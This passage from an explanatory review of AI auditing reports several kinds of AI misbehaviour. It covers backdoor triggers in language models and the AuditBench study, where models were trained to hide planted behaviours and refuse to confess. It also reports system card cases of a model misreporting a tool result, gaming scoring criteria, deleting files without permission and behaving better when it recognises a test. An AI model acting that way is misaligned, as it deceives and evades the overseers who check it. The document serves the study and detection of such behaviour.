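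The trigger thus seems to work largely through parts the model already uses for language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defences could exploit this overlap, but it means an auditor can't count on finding a separate, suspicious-looking circuit. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that, in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger crosses the middle layers in a form that a search for language-like activations would miss.

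A backdoor may also respond to more than one trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with words other than the original trigger, and found that those words also set off the harmful behaviour. Having several triggers makes a working one easier to find. But an auditor who finds one can't assume it is the phrase the attacker planted, or that blocking it will make the model safe.

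### AuditBench

Many worrying behaviours don't depend on a fixed phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator finds such behaviours with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

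Each behaviour was trained into two sets of models. The first set was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned from conversations with the confessions edited out. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions gives 56 models.

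The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and the attempt succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. This standard is generous, since an auditor would still have to find out which guess is right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

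| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the target continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the target write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Has the target continue a reply that the tool has started | 51.6% |
| The same three, without scaffolding | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
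| Petri | Supplies results from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns all the target's responses together. These are black-box tools, which don't require access to the target's internals. The five white-box tools, which use those internals, are honesty steering, a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into token predictions.

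The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Target's training | Average over tools | White-box tools compared with chat only | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | 51.3% | 6.7 points better | 86.6% |
| Documents, KTO | – | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations, SFT | – | Within 1 point | – |
| Conversations, KTO | 22.2% | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat only |

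Text completion probably works so well on the first two groups because those models learned their behaviour by predicting documents about it. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden behaviour. They also warn that behaviours instilled by such narrow training may leave clearer internal traces than behaviours that develop gradually.

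White-box tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents with SFT, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It did so in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, which returned features about AI governance and criticism of government. The count was higher with activation oracles (14) and with scaffolded prefilling and text completion (15 each).

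Ordinary review of the transcripts also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. Some models continued past the end of their reply and invented a message from the user. The researchers traced this to the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

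### The gap between tool and agent

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour, partly because the agent may hardly use it. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. For behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models, the agent succeeded with the plain version in only about 15% of runs.

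Evidence can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it tested the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

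In other cases, the agent had a clue but didn't interpret it correctly. One model wrote code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and never tested for this behaviour. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

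These failures are partly due to the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than current agents. A stronger agent might try more inputs or interpret the features better. A similar gap could still affect attribution graphs, because a graph that contains the right feature is useful only if the auditor thinks of the right follow-up test.

### What AuditBench did and didn't test

None of the tools in AuditBench produces an attribution graph or scores input tokens. The sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. These tools indicate what the model represents, but not which part of the input caused an output. Steering intervenes on the model, but AuditBench used it to draw out a confession rather than to find a cause.

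The agent's own follow-up questions come closest to input–output tracing. With scaffolded user sampling, the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, which is a counterfactual replacement of one part of the prompt. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas none of the white-box tools helped.

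AuditBench is good evidence that generating varied inputs is better at finding planted behaviours than reading activations on general prompts. It does not show whether tracing would help once the agent has found an odd response. Circuit Oracle's secret-word test did use attribution graphs, but its agents knew there was a word to find.

### Tracing in pre-release assessments

Few researchers had applied circuit methods to practical safety problems before 2026. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 70 works and found that most circuit analysis covered simple grammar or arithmetic. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes two cases in which researchers used attribution graphs as part of assessing a commercial model.

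In the first, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Automated behavioural tests had already revealed this pattern. A sparse autoencoder then showed that features related to deception were active, which raised the question of whether Opus meant to mislead.

The attribution graph suggested that Opus had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When Opus wrote its reply, one route carried a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result and another carried "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation. The second route determined the output, and Opus wrote 491. Features related to deception became active after that, and an activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that Opus didn't insert the number to deceive, but then recognised that its statement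 was misleading.

The graph provided a specific explanation that the behavioural tests hadn't, and it corrected a more alarming reading of the features. But Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether Opus would then report 492. A simpler test might also have separated the explanations by leaving out of the prompt the details needed to calculate the answer in advance. Opus should then report the tool's result correctly, unless something else was making it misreport.

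In the second case, Opus repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, the wrong answer that training had rewarded on this problem. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Opus read the problem, which suggests it had memorised the answer. The incorrect training label already pointed to that explanation, so the graph mostly confirmed it.

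In both cases, and in ADAG's analysis of harmful medical advice, the researchers had a strange output before they drew the graph. Tracing was useful for diagnosing these behaviours, but the researchers did not use the graphs to discover them.

Other white-box methods can help discover hidden behaviours. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic monitored training transcripts for unusually high activation of features linked to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on.

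This search doesn't need a known bad output, but it can only find behaviours that occur in the transcripts and activate a feature on the list. A reviewer could also have noticed the file search from the text alone, but the features help reviewers decide which of a very large number of transcripts to read.

Anthropic also tested what made an early version of this model take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut transcripts off just before such an action, steered the model and let it continue. Steering along directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, while directions for frustration or paranoia made them less likely and made the model deliberate more before acting. Ordinary testing couldn't provide this causal evidence, though it concerns the model's internal states rather than particular parts of the prompt.

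In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude-based investigator that uses a natural-language autoencoder to help it read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one transcript, an early version of the model claimed that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder described the claim as invented.

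The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The autoencoder adds evidence that the model represented it as false, which would make an honest mistake less likely. However, autoencoder descriptions can contain invented details, and they didn't help auditors predict the causes of behaviour in the CHIVE tests. The card's section on white-box analysis relies on this method and doesn't mention attribution graphs.

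### Two ways to judge an explanation

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda that Fazl Barez published in January 2026, proposes judging explanations by what people can do with them. Researchers often accept an explanation because it seems reasonable, but an intervention is a harder test because it can fail.

Suppose a medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old, and a component that contributed to this advice appears to respond to age. The component might instead respond to risk factors in general. Barez's proposed system would test the component on young patients with many risk factors and on older patients with few. The system would then explain the result in medical terms, and a doctor who thought the model was relying too much on age could ask for a correction. The system would change the model's weights and check for side effects.

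Barez would judge explanations mainly by how many known errors experts catch with them, compared with how many they catch with the model's own reasoning, a map of highlighted words or no explanation. A second measure would be how often explanations lead experts to reject correct answers. An explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis would count as a failure, even if the doctor found it clear.

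The agenda is a proposal without results, and one of its premises is too strong. Barez argues that if an edit based on a located cause fixes the problem, the location was correct. But Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to the supposedly important ones, so an edit may fix the problem even if the original cause lies elsewhere.

Checks on a correction can also be circular. In one of Barez's examples, a doctor asks the system to stop hair colour from influencing decisions about surgery. The system adjusts the medical model until a second model, which reads its activations, answers "No" when asked whether hair colour matters. It then checks the correction by asking the second model again. The medical model could come to produce activations that yield "No" while hair colour still affects its advice. A better check would be to change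 the hair colour in new cases and compare the advice, and Barez does propose testing explanations by changing the factors they name.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore favours tasks that don't need a complete explanation, and summarises one aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw into monitoring code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. They don't have to prove that the model is safe in every situation. No collection of traces could prove that for the coding assistant with the secret phrase.

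The team also wants researchers to test methods on tasks with measurable results, compare them with strong simple alternatives, and use model internals where standard techniques fail. AuditBench shows the value of such comparisons, since sparse autoencoders raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs, but scaffolded prompting raised it to 15.

A method that performs worse than prompting on current test models could still be needed for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Test recognition is already a practical problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed one direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour in its automated audits rose moderately, while suppressing random directions had a much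 smaller effect. It would have been difficult to get this evidence through ordinary prompting, although Anthropic got it by steering the model, not by tracing.

One experiment could combine the two standards. Two groups of auditors would investigate the same odd responses from models with planted behaviours. One group would have attribution graphs, while the other could only edit the prompt and rerun the model. The researchers would know the planted behaviours, so they could count how often each group identified the right one and how often it wrongly attributed a behaviour to a model.
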